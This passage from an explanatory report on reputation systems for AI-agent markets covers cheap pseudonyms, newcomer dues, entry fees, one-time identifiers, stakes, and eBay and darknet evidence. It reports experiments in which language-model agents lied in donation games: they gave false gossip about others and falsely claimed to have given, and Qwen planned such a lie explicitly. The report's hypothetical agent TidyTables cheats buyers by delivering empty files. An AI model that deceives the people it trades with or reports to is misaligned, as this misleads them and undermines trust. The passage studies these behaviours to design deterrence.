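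Merchants did not correct themselves in this way when the prompt stated the reputation rule but did not include the note. This is a problem for deterrence, because even if the principal of TidyTables sees its income fall, its agent will change course only if something connects the fall to the empty files. The prompt in the donation game stated that connection in advance, whereas a merchant has to infer it from a noisy drop in sales.

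### Refusals that cost money

These experiments only weakly test whether agents will punish cheaters at their own expense. In the donation game, refusing a cheater saves the donor 1 unit, so punishing also serves the donor's own interest. By contrast, a buyer who avoids TidyTables must pay 30 cents more. Zhu and colleagues describe their gossip as cost-free and leave costly sanctions to future work.

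Their market comes closer. A buyer who expects low quality gets 1 from the cheaper, standard product and nothing from refusing to trade, so a selfish buyer will keep buying from a known cheater but choose the standard product. The seller's gain from cheating is g = 3 − 2 = 1, and its loss in each later round is L = 2 − 1 = 1, so deterrence requires a discount factor of d ≥ 0.5. If buyers refused to trade, L would be 2 and a discount factor of one third would be enough. Buying the standard product is a milder penalty than refusing to trade, but buyers have a selfish reason to impose it.

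### Can agents learn this without being told?

Language models are trained on a lot of text about gossip and reputation, so it is hard to tell whether they work out the value of a good reputation or recall it. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *The Reciprocity Gradient* by training neural networks that have never seen any text. Each agent chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1, and what signal, also from 0 to 1, to send about those who give to it. The signals have no agreed meaning at the start.

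Learning to give is difficult because the reward is delayed and indirect. A gift changes the recipient's signal, which changes the donor's reputation, which then changes how much later partners give. Ordinary trial-and-error methods have only the immediate loss to learn from and, much later, a payoff that many other events have also affected.

In Lin and colleagues' method, the agent models how each other agent responds, using only what it can observe, and calculates how a small change in its own gift would affect its future income. Suppose giving one more unit raises the donor's reputation by 0.1, each later partner gives 0.1 more as a result, and a gift is worth five times its size to whoever receives it. Each later partner's extra gift is then worth 0.5 to the donor, who recovers the original unit after two partners.

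In the main test, a single learner faced one agent that never gave and another that gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Learners trained with standard methods, including one that adjusts rewards according to reputation, learned to give almost nothing to anyone.

When each pair could meet only once, the learner's payoff fell to 79%. It still gave more to some partners than to others, but it now sent the same signal about everyone, so its reports carried no information. The reporting problem recurs here because an agent that won't meet the same partner twice gains too little from an accurate report to learn to write one.

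The other agents in these tests followed fixed rules, and the one that gave already responded to reputation. The learner therefore learned to do well under an existing norm, which is much easier than inventing one. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work by Anastassacos and colleagues (2021), in which a whole population learned together and cooperation did not arise unless the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra reward.

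### Lies, accomplices and permanent names

Some models misreport without being told to. In Zhu and colleagues' games, Gemini once praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing, and Qwen condemned a donor that had given and urged others to refuse it. Cooperation in the games with gossip still reached the levels in the table.

Deliberate lying reduced giving more. In a further test, donors could also publish their own account of their actions. DeepSeek in thinking mode still always gave and always told the truth, and o4-mini gave 94% of the time. But giving fell from 69% to zero with Qwen, from 73% to 22% with Kimi, and from 94% to 15% with Llama. Llama's reports were truthful 15% of the time, which matches its rate of giving, as we would expect if it always claimed to have given.

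Qwen explained in one first round that it would keep its unit and claim to have cooperated because nobody had a track record yet. It expected the recipient to contradict the claim, but thought that later readers might not know whom to believe. This was a mistake in the long run, because agents running Qwen ended up earning nothing.

Zhu and colleagues also added two accomplices who gave nothing, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the accomplices, because they compared the reports with their own experience and gave less to agents who repeatedly refused to give. Two accomplices are a mild test, however, because a principal that can register names for almost nothing could add hundreds, and the agents' own experience would then cover only a small part of the log.

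Agents in Zhu and colleagues' donation game kept the same names throughout, so a bad report about a cheater reached its next partner. Suppose one agent could take a new name each time it refused to give, and donors gave to anyone without a bad report. Over its eight turns, that agent would receive 5 units four times and give nothing, earning 20 units where an honest agent earns 16.

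## What changes when a cheater can return under a new name?

Cheaters gain by changing names in that example because donors treat an unknown name as well as a proven one. A market can reduce this gain by treating unknown names worse, but honest newcomers then get the same poor treatment. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much of this harm to newcomers a market can avoid.

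### A game with free names

In their game, traders meet in random pairs every round, and each either cooperates or defects. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the trader choosing the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

After each round, a fraction α of the traders leave for good and the same number of newcomers replace them. If α = 0.1, a trader stays for ten rounds on average. Traders don't know in advance when they will leave, so 1 − α, the chance of still being there next round, serves as the discount factor. Everyone can see the complete and accurate history of every name. Before each round, traders can swap their name for a new one for free, and nobody can tell those who do from real newcomers.

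If names are permanent, Milgrom and colleagues' rule of punishing anyone who broke it in the previous round keeps traders honest. A cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round if still in the market. If α is the chance of leaving before then, cheating brings no net gain on average as long as 2(1 − α) ≥ 1, or α ≤ 1/2.

This rule fails when new names are free. A cheater takes 2 from one partner, changes names and takes 2 from the next, while honest traders earn 1.

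Traders could punish everybody by refusing to cooperate ever again after the first defection, so that a cheater could not escape punishment by taking a new name. But Friedman and Resnick also assume that each trader sometimes defects by accident, for example because a network connection drops. One accident can then end cooperation, as with contagion, and shorter punishments do not help in a large market. A malicious player could also end cooperation for fun.

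### Making newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers pay dues, which means accepting worse terms until they have a record. When an established trader in good standing meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates, and a public random signal determines whether the established trader cooperates or defects. In all other cases, traders in good standing cooperate with each other. Nobody cooperates with a trader who has broken these rules, so that trader does best to take a new name and pay dues again.

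The dues have to cancel the gain of 1 from cheating. Suppose established traders collect dues in a fraction q of rounds. A cheater who returns as a newcomer meets an established trader with probability 1 − α and then loses 2 if dues are being collected. With probability α, the cheater meets another newcomer and misses the extra 1 that an established trader would have taken. In a large market where mistakes are rare, cheating stops paying when

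(1 − α)·q·[2(1 − α) + α] = 1, or q = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

At α = 0.1, established traders must collect dues in about 58% of rounds. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the established trader gains 1, so their combined payoff falls by 1. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95.

The loss from free names depends on how long traders stay. It is about 0.5% if they stay for a hundred rounds on average, and 14% if they stay for four. A market full of short-lived agents would therefore lose much more than one with long-lived sellers.

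Dues can take many forms. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, but send goods to an established buyer at once. New sellers might have to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick then prove that traders can't do noticeably better under any other rule. More exactly, if α is below 0.3 and mistakes are rare, but the market is large enough for many mistakes to happen each round, no equilibrium gives an average payoff significantly above 1 − α/(2 − α). An equilibrium here is a set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only their own strategy.

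The proof first shows why a large market cannot spare honest newcomers. Imposing dues only after a round in which somebody cheated would work in a small market without accidents. But if 10,000 traders each defect by accident 1% of the time, there are about 100 such defections every round, give or take ten, so one deliberate defection hardly changes how the market treats the next newcomers. A rule could make their treatment depend on what a few particular traders do, but not on what most of them do.

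Most traders can expect the same treatment under a new name whether or not they have just cheated. An established name deters them from cheating only if it is worth more than a new one by at least the gain from cheating.

The second part of the proof finds the least wasteful way to create that difference. Every defection wastes 1 unit. When an established trader defects against a newcomer, the difference grows from both sides because the newcomer loses and the established trader gains. If newcomers instead defect against each other, or start with small deals that earn them little, established traders gain nothing, so creating the same difference wastes more. Friedman and Resnick calculate the smallest number of defections that can sustain the difference, and it matches the number under the dues rule.

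This result depends on several assumptions. The number of new names must vary by chance, which is why traders in the model occasionally lose a name by accident. Otherwise, traders expecting exactly 100 newcomers could notice the 101st and punish everyone. If accidents became so rare that a large market usually had none, the threat of collective punishment would work again. Real newcomers must also keep arriving, since dues waste little if hardly anyone is new.

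The theorem also assumes that nobody files a false report and that each trader uses only one name at a time, which makes the result optimistic for a real registry. It therefore gives the loss caused by free names when the record is otherwise perfect.

### How long must dues last?

A simplified version uses the earlier example with g = 3, L = 1 and d = 0.9. Suppose newcomers must work without profit for n rounds and receive payment only after delivery, so they have no chance to cheat during that time. A cheater who returns under a new name loses

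d + d² + … + dⁿ = 9(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The dues must make a cheater lose at least 3 in total. A cheater loses 2.4 over three rounds of dues and 3.1 over four, so dues must last four rounds.

With permanent names, a four-round ban had the same effect, but only reported traders suffered it. With free names, every honest newcomer goes through the same four rounds and loses about 3.4 of the 10 units they could otherwise expect to earn, valued at the time they enter. This loss from free names is larger than the 5% in Friedman and Resnick's game, mainly because the gain from cheating in this example is three times the profit from an honest deal.

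For TidyTables, which gains $1.20 by cheating and earns 80 cents on an honest job, two unpaid jobs under the name CleanRows would be enough. This assumes buyers learn about the first empty file before the next sale. Dues must last fifteen rounds if TidyTables can cheat four buyers in a row before its name becomes useless, and no period is long enough if it can cheat five. Slow reports also hurt honest newcomers, because dues must be longer to make up for the delay.

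### Whom does an entry fee exclude?

A market can replace dues with a fee for each new name. An honest trader pays once, while a whitewasher pays after every offence. The fee does not require anyone to judge who cheated, whereas a trader loses a stake only when found to have cheated. A long registration process can have a similar effect, but it wastes everybody's time, while a fee only transfers money.

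In the simplest version, the market shares each round's fees equally among the previous round's traders. If everyone stays equally long, honest traders can expect to get their fee back. But traders who plan to leave soon cannot, and others may stay only to collect the payments. The operator could instead keep the money or give it to charity, but then some honest traders will not find joining worthwhile.

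Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with rich traders who care only a hundredth as much about each dollar as poor ones do. At α = 0.1, a place in the market is worth at most 10 units to either group. A fee F cancels a rich trader's gain of 1 from cheating only if 0.9 × 0.01 × F ≥ 1, which requires a fee of at least about 111. The poor will pay no more than 10, so any fee they would accept is too low to stop the rich from cheating.

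Sellers of different sizes create the same problem in an agent market. A fee of about $1.33 would deter TidyTables from cheating one buyer and returning in the next round. A seller that earns 0.4 cents on each one-cent sale would need more than 330 sales to recover that fee. If both must pay the same registration fee, it will either shut out the small seller or be too low to deter TidyTables.

### One name that its holder cannot replace

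Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, a free name that a person can obtain only once in a given market. Traders may still use ordinary names, but others defect against anyone who does. Choosing the identifier therefore commits a trader to live with its record, and in equilibrium everyone chooses it. Newcomers no longer have to pay dues, and nobody is excluded for lack of money.

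Someone must check that each person gets only one name, but that intermediary doesn't have to learn which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick use a blind signature, which they explain with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. A trader writes a new name on a letter and seals it in an envelope with carbon paper.
2. She signs the outside with her real signature and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks the signature and confirms that she has not asked for a name in this market before.
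4. It signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
5. She opens the returned envelope and shows other traders the signed letter, which does not reveal who she is.

In the digital version, the name is a public key, a number that others can use to check messages signed with the matching private key. The trader disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random factor, constructed so that she can remove its effect after the intermediary has signed. She then has a valid signature on a key that the intermediary has never seen.

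The intermediary could still guess who owns a new name by watching which one appears just after a request, so traders should wait a random time before using theirs. Some people may borrow or buy the real identities of others to obtain extra names. Only one intermediary can serve each market, unless competing ones share their lists of applicants. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the position and auditing whoever wins it.

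The scheme also needs a reliable way to recognise each applicant, which present-day personhood credentials are meant to provide. For AI agents, the applicant would have to be the principal, because checking the software instead would let one principal obtain a name for every copy it runs.

It is harder to decide how widely a single name should apply. A name for all online auctions would provide more history and leave a cheater fewer places to go. It would also reveal connections people may have good reason to hide, such as the fact that a seller of children's toys also sells sex toys. Permanent names also make false reports more damaging, because an innocent trader can't start again either. This matters little in Friedman and Resnick's game, because a mistake leads to only one round of punishment.

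### Whitewashers in a changing population

Traders may copy whatever has worked for others rather than calculate their best strategy. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang study populations in which strategies that earn more become more common. In their model, a whitewasher always defects and changes names after every encounter.

Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates with strangers and then copies the partner's previous move. A whitewasher exploits it by defecting and then returning under a new name. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, a whitewasher earns 5 every round against tit-for-tat players, who earn 3 from each other. Whitewashers therefore spread, as long as players cooperate with at least some strangers. A charge for each new name stops them if it exceeds 2/w, where w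 is the chance of another round. At w = 0.9, that is about 2.2.

Feldman and Chuang then add shared records by using image scoring in a donation game, where the donor gives up c and the recipient gains b. "Discriminators" help recipients with good marks and help strangers with probability p. If half the players start with good marks, discriminators can defeat whitewashers only if p is below 50%, and it may need to be lower still. Their formula gives a limit of about 35% when b = 5, c = 1, records are perfect, there are ten rounds on average and one player in ten is a whitewasher.

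Once the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff is p(b − c)/2 per round, so discriminators who help 35% of strangers (p = 0.35) earn only 35% of what full cooperation would bring. That is a 65% loss, compared with 5% under Friedman and Resnick's dues. Part of the difference comes from image scoring, which gives discriminators a bad mark for turning away strangers, while Friedman and Resnick's rule treats collecting dues from a newcomer as proper conduct.

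The result also depends on the marks agents start with. If everyone starts with a good mark, discriminators can sometimes win even when they help more than half of strangers, but if everyone starts with a bad mark, whitewashers always win. More rounds also favour whitewashers, because an ordinary cheater's record gets worse over time while a whitewasher always looks new.

### Lending to people with free accounts

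*Credit and Anonymity* (Schneider and Taudien, 2024) shows that lending can work without collateral, even though credit seems especially vulnerable to whitewashing, in which a borrower defaults and opens another account. Each account starts with a low credit limit, which rises as the borrower repays. After a default, lenders refuse that account permanently. The borrower can open another for free but must start again at the low limit, which makes repaying worthwhile.

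This works only if lenders offer less than borrowers would willingly repay. Suppose instead that each lender offers the full amount a borrower would willingly repay, and that accounts are either new or established. A borrower who defaults loses the difference in value between an established account and a new one. That loss is the same whether the borrower's current account is new or established, so both would get the same credit limit. An established account then has no advantage over a new one, so borrowers have no reason to repay and lending falls to zero. Schneider and Taudien prove the same result for any number of reputation levels.

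Lenders must therefore offer new accounts less than they could safely lend in a single deal. But each lender and new borrower would prefer a larger loan, and they ignore how it lowers the value of everyone else's reputation. Dues can fail the same way in a service market if buyers compete for cheap newcomers by offering them full terms. In Friedman and Resnick's game, established traders have a selfish reason to collect dues, because they keep part of what newcomers lose. Schneider and Taudien suggest that lenders could also blacklist borrowers who ask for more than the agreed limit.

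In Schneider and Taudien's illustrative example, even a fully established borrower can obtain only about 58% of the efficient quantity of goods on credit under the best system with free accounts. Charging the best account fee and sharing the proceeds among holders of active accounts raises this to about 85%. But the model assumes that all borrowers are alike, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a fee would exclude poor borrowers.

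Their result also assumes that finding a lender takes time. A borrower who builds up a second account loses chances to use the first, so one account is best. Schneider and Taudien acknowledge that if borrowers could deal with any number of lenders at once, they would open endless accounts and lending would disappear. They expect that even a small cost of contacting each additional lender would prevent this. For software that can contact thousands of lenders in a minute, that cost may be close to zero. Borrowers in the model also can't build a reputation by trading with themselves, as the principal of TidyTables does with its thirty house customers.

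### Do people make newcomers pay?

*Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) tested free name changes in a laboratory experiment with 288 students. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer could send a seller up to 10 units. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the seller decided how much to return. In two of the three versions, buyers then rated sellers, and later buyers saw the ratings. In one of those two, sellers could erase their ratings and appear as new. Real newcomers also joined during the game, so buyers could not tell them apart from sellers who had erased their ratings.

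| | Average amount sent | Buyer's average profit on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that sellers cannot erase | 7.04 | 61% |
| Ratings that sellers can erase | 6.00 | 36% |
| No ratings | 5.16 | 16% |

When changing names was free, ratings lost much of their benefit, though probably not all. The profit difference between erasable ratings and no ratings was only weakly significant in some tests and not significant in others.

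Sellers erased their ratings in 28% of the rounds in which they could, usually when they had one more bad rating than good. Buyers sent sellers with that record an average of 3.29, compared with 4.88 for sellers who appeared new and 6.79 for sellers with one more good rating than bad. Newcomers therefore received less than sellers with good records, but the difference was too small to deter cheating, and opportunistic sellers earned more than those who shared fairly.

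In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) worked with an established postcard dealer who had more than 2,000 net positive ratings. The dealer sold matched pairs of lots of old postcards under his usual name and seven new ones, and the lots in each pair were assigned to names at random. He gave the same service under every name, so buyers had little besides the seller's record to tell the names apart.

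Among 198 pairs, the established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 18%.

Newcomers did worse, as Friedman and Resnick predicted, but this doesn't prove that fear of whitewashing was the reason. Buyers may consider an unknown seller riskier. In an earlier version of the study, *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003) put the gap at 7.6% and judged it reasonable given the risk to buyers. Wibral adds that some of the difference could come from customers who already knew the dealer.

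A discount that reflects risk may be too small to deter cheating. A seller who takes a buyer's money and keeps the postcards gains roughly the price of one lot. At a discount of 8.1% per sale, the seller would have to sell thirteen lots under a new name to lose that much. The new sellers collected between 5 and 17 good ratings during the experiment, and Resnick and colleagues found no significant change in the price gap as the ratings accumulated. The discount could therefore last for thirteen sales, but the experiment is too small to tell.

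They also gave some of the new sellers one or two bad ratings and compared them with clean new sellers in 35 further pairs. The bad ratings had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay. At the time, the listing page showed only eBay's net score, so a buyer had to click to see the complaints. A new seller with one or two complaints had little reason to change names, because a clean new name would probably not have brought a better price.

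## When does a good reputation make cheating more tempting, and can a deposit prevent it?

In the examples so far, new and established sellers gained the same amount by cheating. An established seller can usually gain more, because a good record brings in more orders. Its principal can build up a reputation honestly, then accept payment for all those orders and deliver nothing.

### More trust, more to steal

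Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model this choice in *Tempting the Agent*. They split an agent's reputation into two parts, each running from 0 to 1. The level F measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity M measures how much evidence supports them. Together they determine the volume v(F, M), the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in each round. Good ratings attract more business when more evidence supports them. In the paper's numerical examples, volume is proportional to √(F·M). If an agent with F = M = 1 handles $1,000 a round, an agent with F = 1 and M = 0.01 handles $100.

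The other quantities are listed below, with values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v(1, 1) | Volume per round of the most reputable agent | $1,000 |
| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of volume | 5% |
| θ | Share of volume that a cheater can take | 50% |
| κR | Cost of getting back into business after cheating | $10 |
| κS | Stake, as a share of volume | to be worked out |
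| a | Cost of locked capital per round, as a share of the stake | 2% |

The stake is a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. Money in a stake can't earn a return elsewhere, and the variable a measures this lost return. The share θ may be below 100% because, for example, customers hold back part of the price until delivery.

In each round, the agent chooses between honest work and cheating. Honest work earns the fee, minus the cost of locking up capital and doing the job well, and good work improves later ratings. Cheating earns the share θ once. The agent then loses its stake, pays κR and continues with a worse reputation or a new name.

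Without a stake, the most reputable agent in the example can either earn $50 in fees or steal $500 and keep $490 after paying the $10 cost of returning. An agent with a tenth of the business can either earn $5 or steal and keep $40 after the same cost. A better reputation raises both the gain from cheating and the future fees that a cheater gives up, so it makes cheating more tempting only if the gain grows faster than those fees.

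### A stake large enough for one round

Suppose the agent looks no further than the current round. Leaving aside the cost of good work, cheating pays better than honesty if

(θ − κS)·v − κR > (f − a·κS)·v,

or, after rearranging,

[θ − f − κS·(1 − a)]·v > κR.

The left side grows with volume as long as the bracket is positive, so a stake that deters the most reputable agent also deters everyone else. The smallest such stake is

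κS = [θ − f − κR/v(1, 1)]/(1 − a).

In the example, this is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.01)/0.98, or about 45% of volume. The agent must deposit $449 to handle $1,000. If it cheats, it keeps $500 − $449 − $10 = $41. If it works honestly, it earns its $50 fee minus $9 for the locked capital, which is also $41.

Less reputable agents need smaller stakes. An agent handling $100 a round needs a stake of about 36%, and one handling less than about $22 needs none, because returning to business after cheating would cost it more than it could gain. The required stake rises when good work costs more. If the top agent must spend $20 to do its $1,000 of work properly, its stake rises to 47%.

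The formula leaves out all future income. An honest agent keeps its reputation and the business that comes with it, while a cheater usually has to rebuild its reputation, so a stake smaller than 45% is normally enough to deter cheating.

### How long does the agent expect to stay?

To include the future, Gatta and colleagues compare the total value of cheating now with the total value of staying honest, and call the difference temptation. They obtain a simple rule for the limiting case in which reputation changes so slowly that the agent can treat it as fixed. Without a stake, temptation then rises with reputation if

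θ > f/(1 − d),

where d is the discount factor. If the agent discounts the future only because it may close down, 1/(1 − d) is the number of rounds it can expect to operate. The rule therefore compares the share an agent can steal with its fee multiplied by its expected number of rounds.

With a fee of 5% and θ at 50%, the fees an agent expects from extra volume equal the amount it could steal when it expects ten more rounds. For each extra dollar of volume per round, an agent could steal 50 cents, but it would earn $1 in fees over twenty rounds and only 25 cents over five. A better reputation therefore gives an agent that expects twenty rounds more reason to stay honest, and one that expects five more reason to cheat.

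Suppose a cheater who returns under a new name gets $10 of business a round. The agent that expects five rounds (d = 0.8) then stays honest while its volume is below $32 and cheats above that. A stake of about 27% would deter it even at $1,000, compared with 45% in the one-round calculation. The agent that expects twenty rounds stays honest without a stake.

Buyers can't easily tell these two agents apart. They can see the ratings, but not whether the principal plans to close the business next week or to sell the name to someone who will use it to cheat.

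A stake also makes honesty less profitable. Each extra dollar of stake reduces the one-time gain from cheating by $1, but costs an honest agent 2 cents every round. Over twenty rounds that adds up to 40 cents, so the stake still reduces temptation. Over a hundred rounds it adds up to $2, so a larger stake increases temptation for an agent with enough business. In the slow-changing case, Gatta and colleagues prove that this never turns an honest agent into a cheater as long as a, the cost of the locked capital per round, is smaller than the fee f. An agent that expects a hundred rounds has so much fee income ahead of it that it would not cheat anyway. If the locked capital cost more than the fee, the proof would no longer hold, and a larger stake might cause more cheating. With a stake of 45% and a fee of 5%, capital would have to cost about 11% per round for that to happen.

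Gatta and colleagues also solved the full problem by computer, assuming that a cheater can take 70% of volume and an honest agent earns 6%. Larger stakes and greater patience generally shrank the range of reputations at which cheating was the best choice. In one set of calculations, with d = 0.9 and slowly changing reputations, agents with strong reputations cheated when there was no stake. Stakes of at most 30% of volume were enough to eliminate cheating, whereas the one-round formula gives 61%. As scores responded faster to recent events, the pattern became less regular, with temptation rising over some ranges of reputation and falling over others. All these values are illustrative and do not come from a real market.

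### Keeping a damaged name

A cheater can accept the bad report and keep its name if its old record is still worth more than a blank one.

An agent with F and M both at 0.9 handles $900 a round. If each round's feedback makes up 5% of its score, cheating once and getting the worst possible rating lowers F to 0.855. With the same maturity, the agent still handles about $877 a round. It has stolen $450 and lost about $1.14 a round in fees. Under a new name, with F and M at the paper's starting values of 0.01, it would handle only $10 a round.

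Gatta and colleagues show that cheating becomes more attractive when the cheater keeps more of its old reputation, if the value of each future reputation is held fixed. In their full calculations, cheating was also generally the best choice in fewer situations when cheaters had to start over.

A registry can make a cheater's old name useless, though it can't force the cheater to take a new one. To do this, it has to count confirmed fraud much more heavily than one bad rating in an average, and lower the name's reputation at least to a newcomer's level. A harsher penalty adds little, because the cheater will drop the name and pay whatever dues or fees newcomers owe.

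The mark also has to distinguish fraud from ordinary poor work. If one crashed server could destroy a reputation that took a thousand jobs to build, honest agents would have less reason to build a good reputation. A registry could reserve the severe mark for cases with good evidence of fraud and let late or mediocre work lower an agent's average gradually.

### Do sellers cheat before they leave?

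Sellers on eBay got worse ratings shortly before they stopped trading. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2006) studied 819 sellers of coins, laptops and Beanie Babies toys. By January 2004, 256 of them had either made no recent transactions or no longer had a valid account. Among the departing sellers whose ratings were still available, 4.38% of the ratings for the last 25 sales were bad, compared with 1.61% over their whole careers. One seller with 22,755 positive ratings received 11 negative ones in her last 25 sales, after 54 in all her earlier sales.

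That seller seems to have exploited a good reputation before leaving, but the average shows a much weaker pattern. More than 95% of the final ratings were still good, so most departing sellers did not cheat all their last customers. The average may understate the problem because it leaves out the 104 sellers whose accounts had become invalid, some of whom eBay may have removed for fraud.

Bad ratings before an exit don't prove that the seller planned to cheat. A seller who falls ill or runs out of money may ship late and then close. Bad ratings can also drive a seller out. Batikas and Kretschmer (2018) found in *Entrepreneurs on the Darknet* that sellers on anonymous markets were more likely to leave after negative feedback.

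The eBay data show no sign that large reputations made cheating more common. Cabral and Hortaçsu looked separately at sellers who left with a share of bad ratings in their last 25 sales that was more than twice their career average. Sellers with many earlier bad ratings were more likely to leave this way, while those with many good ratings were, if anything, less likely, although the estimate for good ratings was too imprecise to rule out no effect. This fits the case in which sellers expect to stay long enough for future income to outweigh the gain from a single theft.

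Sellers also seemed to take less care after their first negative rating. In the published version of their study, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) report that this rating changed a seller's weekly sales growth from 5% to −8%, and that later negative ratings arrived 25% faster. In the working version, laptop sellers made about 93 sales before their first bad rating but only 59 more before their second. Cabral and Hortaçsu looked for signs that buyers had become more willing to complain and found none. A mark that damages a seller's name without making it useless may therefore leave the seller still trading, but with less reason to do good work.

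Illegal markets on the dark web (sites that hide the identity of their users) are like agent markets in that a cheated buyer can't go to court. Cuevas and Christin (2024), in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, studied eight of them between 2011 and 2023. In seven, sellers with better average ratings lasted longer. Sellers rated one point higher on a five-point scale disappeared at a rate 33% to 64% lower.

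Ratings were much less useful for predicting when a seller would disappear. The fifth of sellers with the lowest ratings lasted only slightly less time than a random fifth. A statistical model that also used sales and listings better identified sellers who would leave soon. These results suggest that buyers can't rely on a rating to warn them that a seller is about to leave. But Cuevas and Christin counted every disappearance, including arrests and retirements, so they didn't measure how often sellers left with their customers' money.

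Some cheating does not appear in ratings. On Silk Road, the first large dark-web market, buyers normally paid into escrow, where the site held the money until they confirmed delivery. *Traveling the Silk Road* (2012) found that 97.8% of 184,804 ratings were positive, but suggests that most scams took place outside escrow, where buyers could not leave feedback. Of the roughly 21,000 ratings that mentioned releasing the money before delivery, 1.6% were bad, only slightly more than the 1.4% among all ratings. Buyers may have paid early mainly when they already trusted the seller, or rated the deal before they knew whether the goods would arrive.

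### When the operator leaves with the money

The largest thefts on these markets came from the operators. *Counterfeits on Darknet Markets* (2022) lists five markets that ended in exit scams, in which the owners steal the money customers have left on the site. One was Evolution, which closed in March 2015. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021), it was the largest market at the time and was known for stability and professionalism. Its administrators controlled the escrow and the accounts of both buyers and sellers. Traders took two or three days to realise what had happened. Sellers who moved to another market had to open new accounts, so honest sellers lost their ratings too.

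Cuevas and Christin estimate Evolution's sales at about $44 million over 401 days, or $110,000 a day. Suppose its operators charged a 3% commission and held payments in escrow for ten days (both figures are illustrative). They would have held about $1.1 million at any time, equal to 333 days of commission. Doubling sales would double both the escrow and the commission, so the choice between stealing the escrow and continuing to collect commission would depend on how long they expected to stay in business. Police had seized many rival markets four months earlier, which may have led them to expect less time.

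Not all administrators gave in to the temptation to cheat. Agora became the largest market after Evolution closed. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) reports that Agora's administrators shut it down five months later, citing security concerns, and returned the money to buyers and sellers.

Anyone who holds the stakes of a whole agent market has the same opportunity to run off with the money as Evolution's operators had. A program on a blockchain can hold the stakes instead, so that no administrator can take them, but someone still has to tell the program who cheated.

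### Who decides that an agent loses its stake?

*Tempting the Agent* assumes that every cheater loses its stake. If a cheater loses it only with probability p, the denominator of the one-round formula changes from 1 − a to p − a. In the example, the required stake rises from 45% of volume to 56% if p is 80%, and to 92% if p is 50%, which is almost twice what the agent could steal. Deposits therefore work best where a program can detect the cheating, as with an empty file, and worst where the buyer may never notice it, as when a third of the addresses are invented.

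Taking an honest agent's stake by mistake hurts that agent and makes cheating more tempting, because it reduces the reward for honesty. The top agent in the example earns $41 a round after the cost of its $449 stake. If it wrongly lost the stake in one round out of a hundred, it would lose about 11% of that income on average. At one round in eleven, it would earn almost nothing on average.

Who receives a lost stake also matters. If the money goes to the buyer, a dishonest buyer has a reason to accuse a good seller. If it goes to the judge, the judge has a reason to convict. Destroying the money removes both motives but leaves the victim with no compensation and little reason to report. ERC-8183, a proposed standard for agent jobs, lets an evaluator decide whether to release the buyer's escrowed payment, and a stake would need a similar judge.

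Deposits can nevertheless make language-model sellers more honest, as they did in Lei and colleagues' market.

A cheater may also withdraw the stake before anyone complains. For providers who run AI models for customers, *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) proposes keeping the stake at risk for a fixed period after a provider asks to withdraw it, with the amount at risk falling steadily to zero. With a stake of $449 and a period of twenty rounds, a provider would lose about $225 if its cheating was discovered after ten rounds, and about $112 if it was discovered after fifteen. Keeping the whole stake at risk until the end of the period would stop the penalty from shrinking, but honest providers would have to wait longer for their money.

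The deposit must also cover a sudden increase in orders. TidyTables gains $1.20 from each $2 job it does not do, so a deposit of just over $1.20 per job would deter it if cheaters always lost their deposits. But if the market sets the deposit at $12 because TidyTables had ten orders yesterday, its principal can accept a thousand today, do none of them, and gain $1,200. To prevent this, the market has to limit the number of open orders to what the deposit covers.

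### The cost to honest sellers

Stakes can also lead honest agents to do worse work. Good work improves an agent's ratings, which later bring it more business. In the example, a stake of 45% reduces the profit on each dollar of that business from 5 cents to 4.1, before the cost of the work, so the agent has less reason to improve its ratings. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for agents for whom cheating is never profitable, a larger stake never increases the effort they put into quality and may reduce it. They do not estimate by how much.

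They conclude that a market should set the lowest stake that still deters cheating. It can also reduce the cost of locked capital by paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that agents could not easily use elsewhere. But such assets may be a poor deterrent if their price can fall before the agent cheats.

Small sellers may find it harder to raise the money for a deposit than to bear the cost of locking it up. For example, an honest seller might do a thousand one-cent jobs a day and earn 0.4 cents on each, or $4 a day. Cheating would gain it 0.6 cents per job. If the market requires a 0.6-cent deposit on each job and holds it for thirty days in case of complaints, the seller needs $180 in deposits at any time. At 5% a year, locking up $180 costs only $9 a year, while the seller earns almost $1,500.

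But the seller needs the $180, or 45 days of profit at that volume, before it can do a thousand jobs a day, and a newcomer without a record may find it hard to borrow. If it had only $6, it could start at about 33 jobs a day and would take around five months to reach a thousand, even if it put all its profits into deposits. An established rival with spare cash could start at full size on the first day. An honest seller does get its deposit back, which is an advantage over an entry fee.

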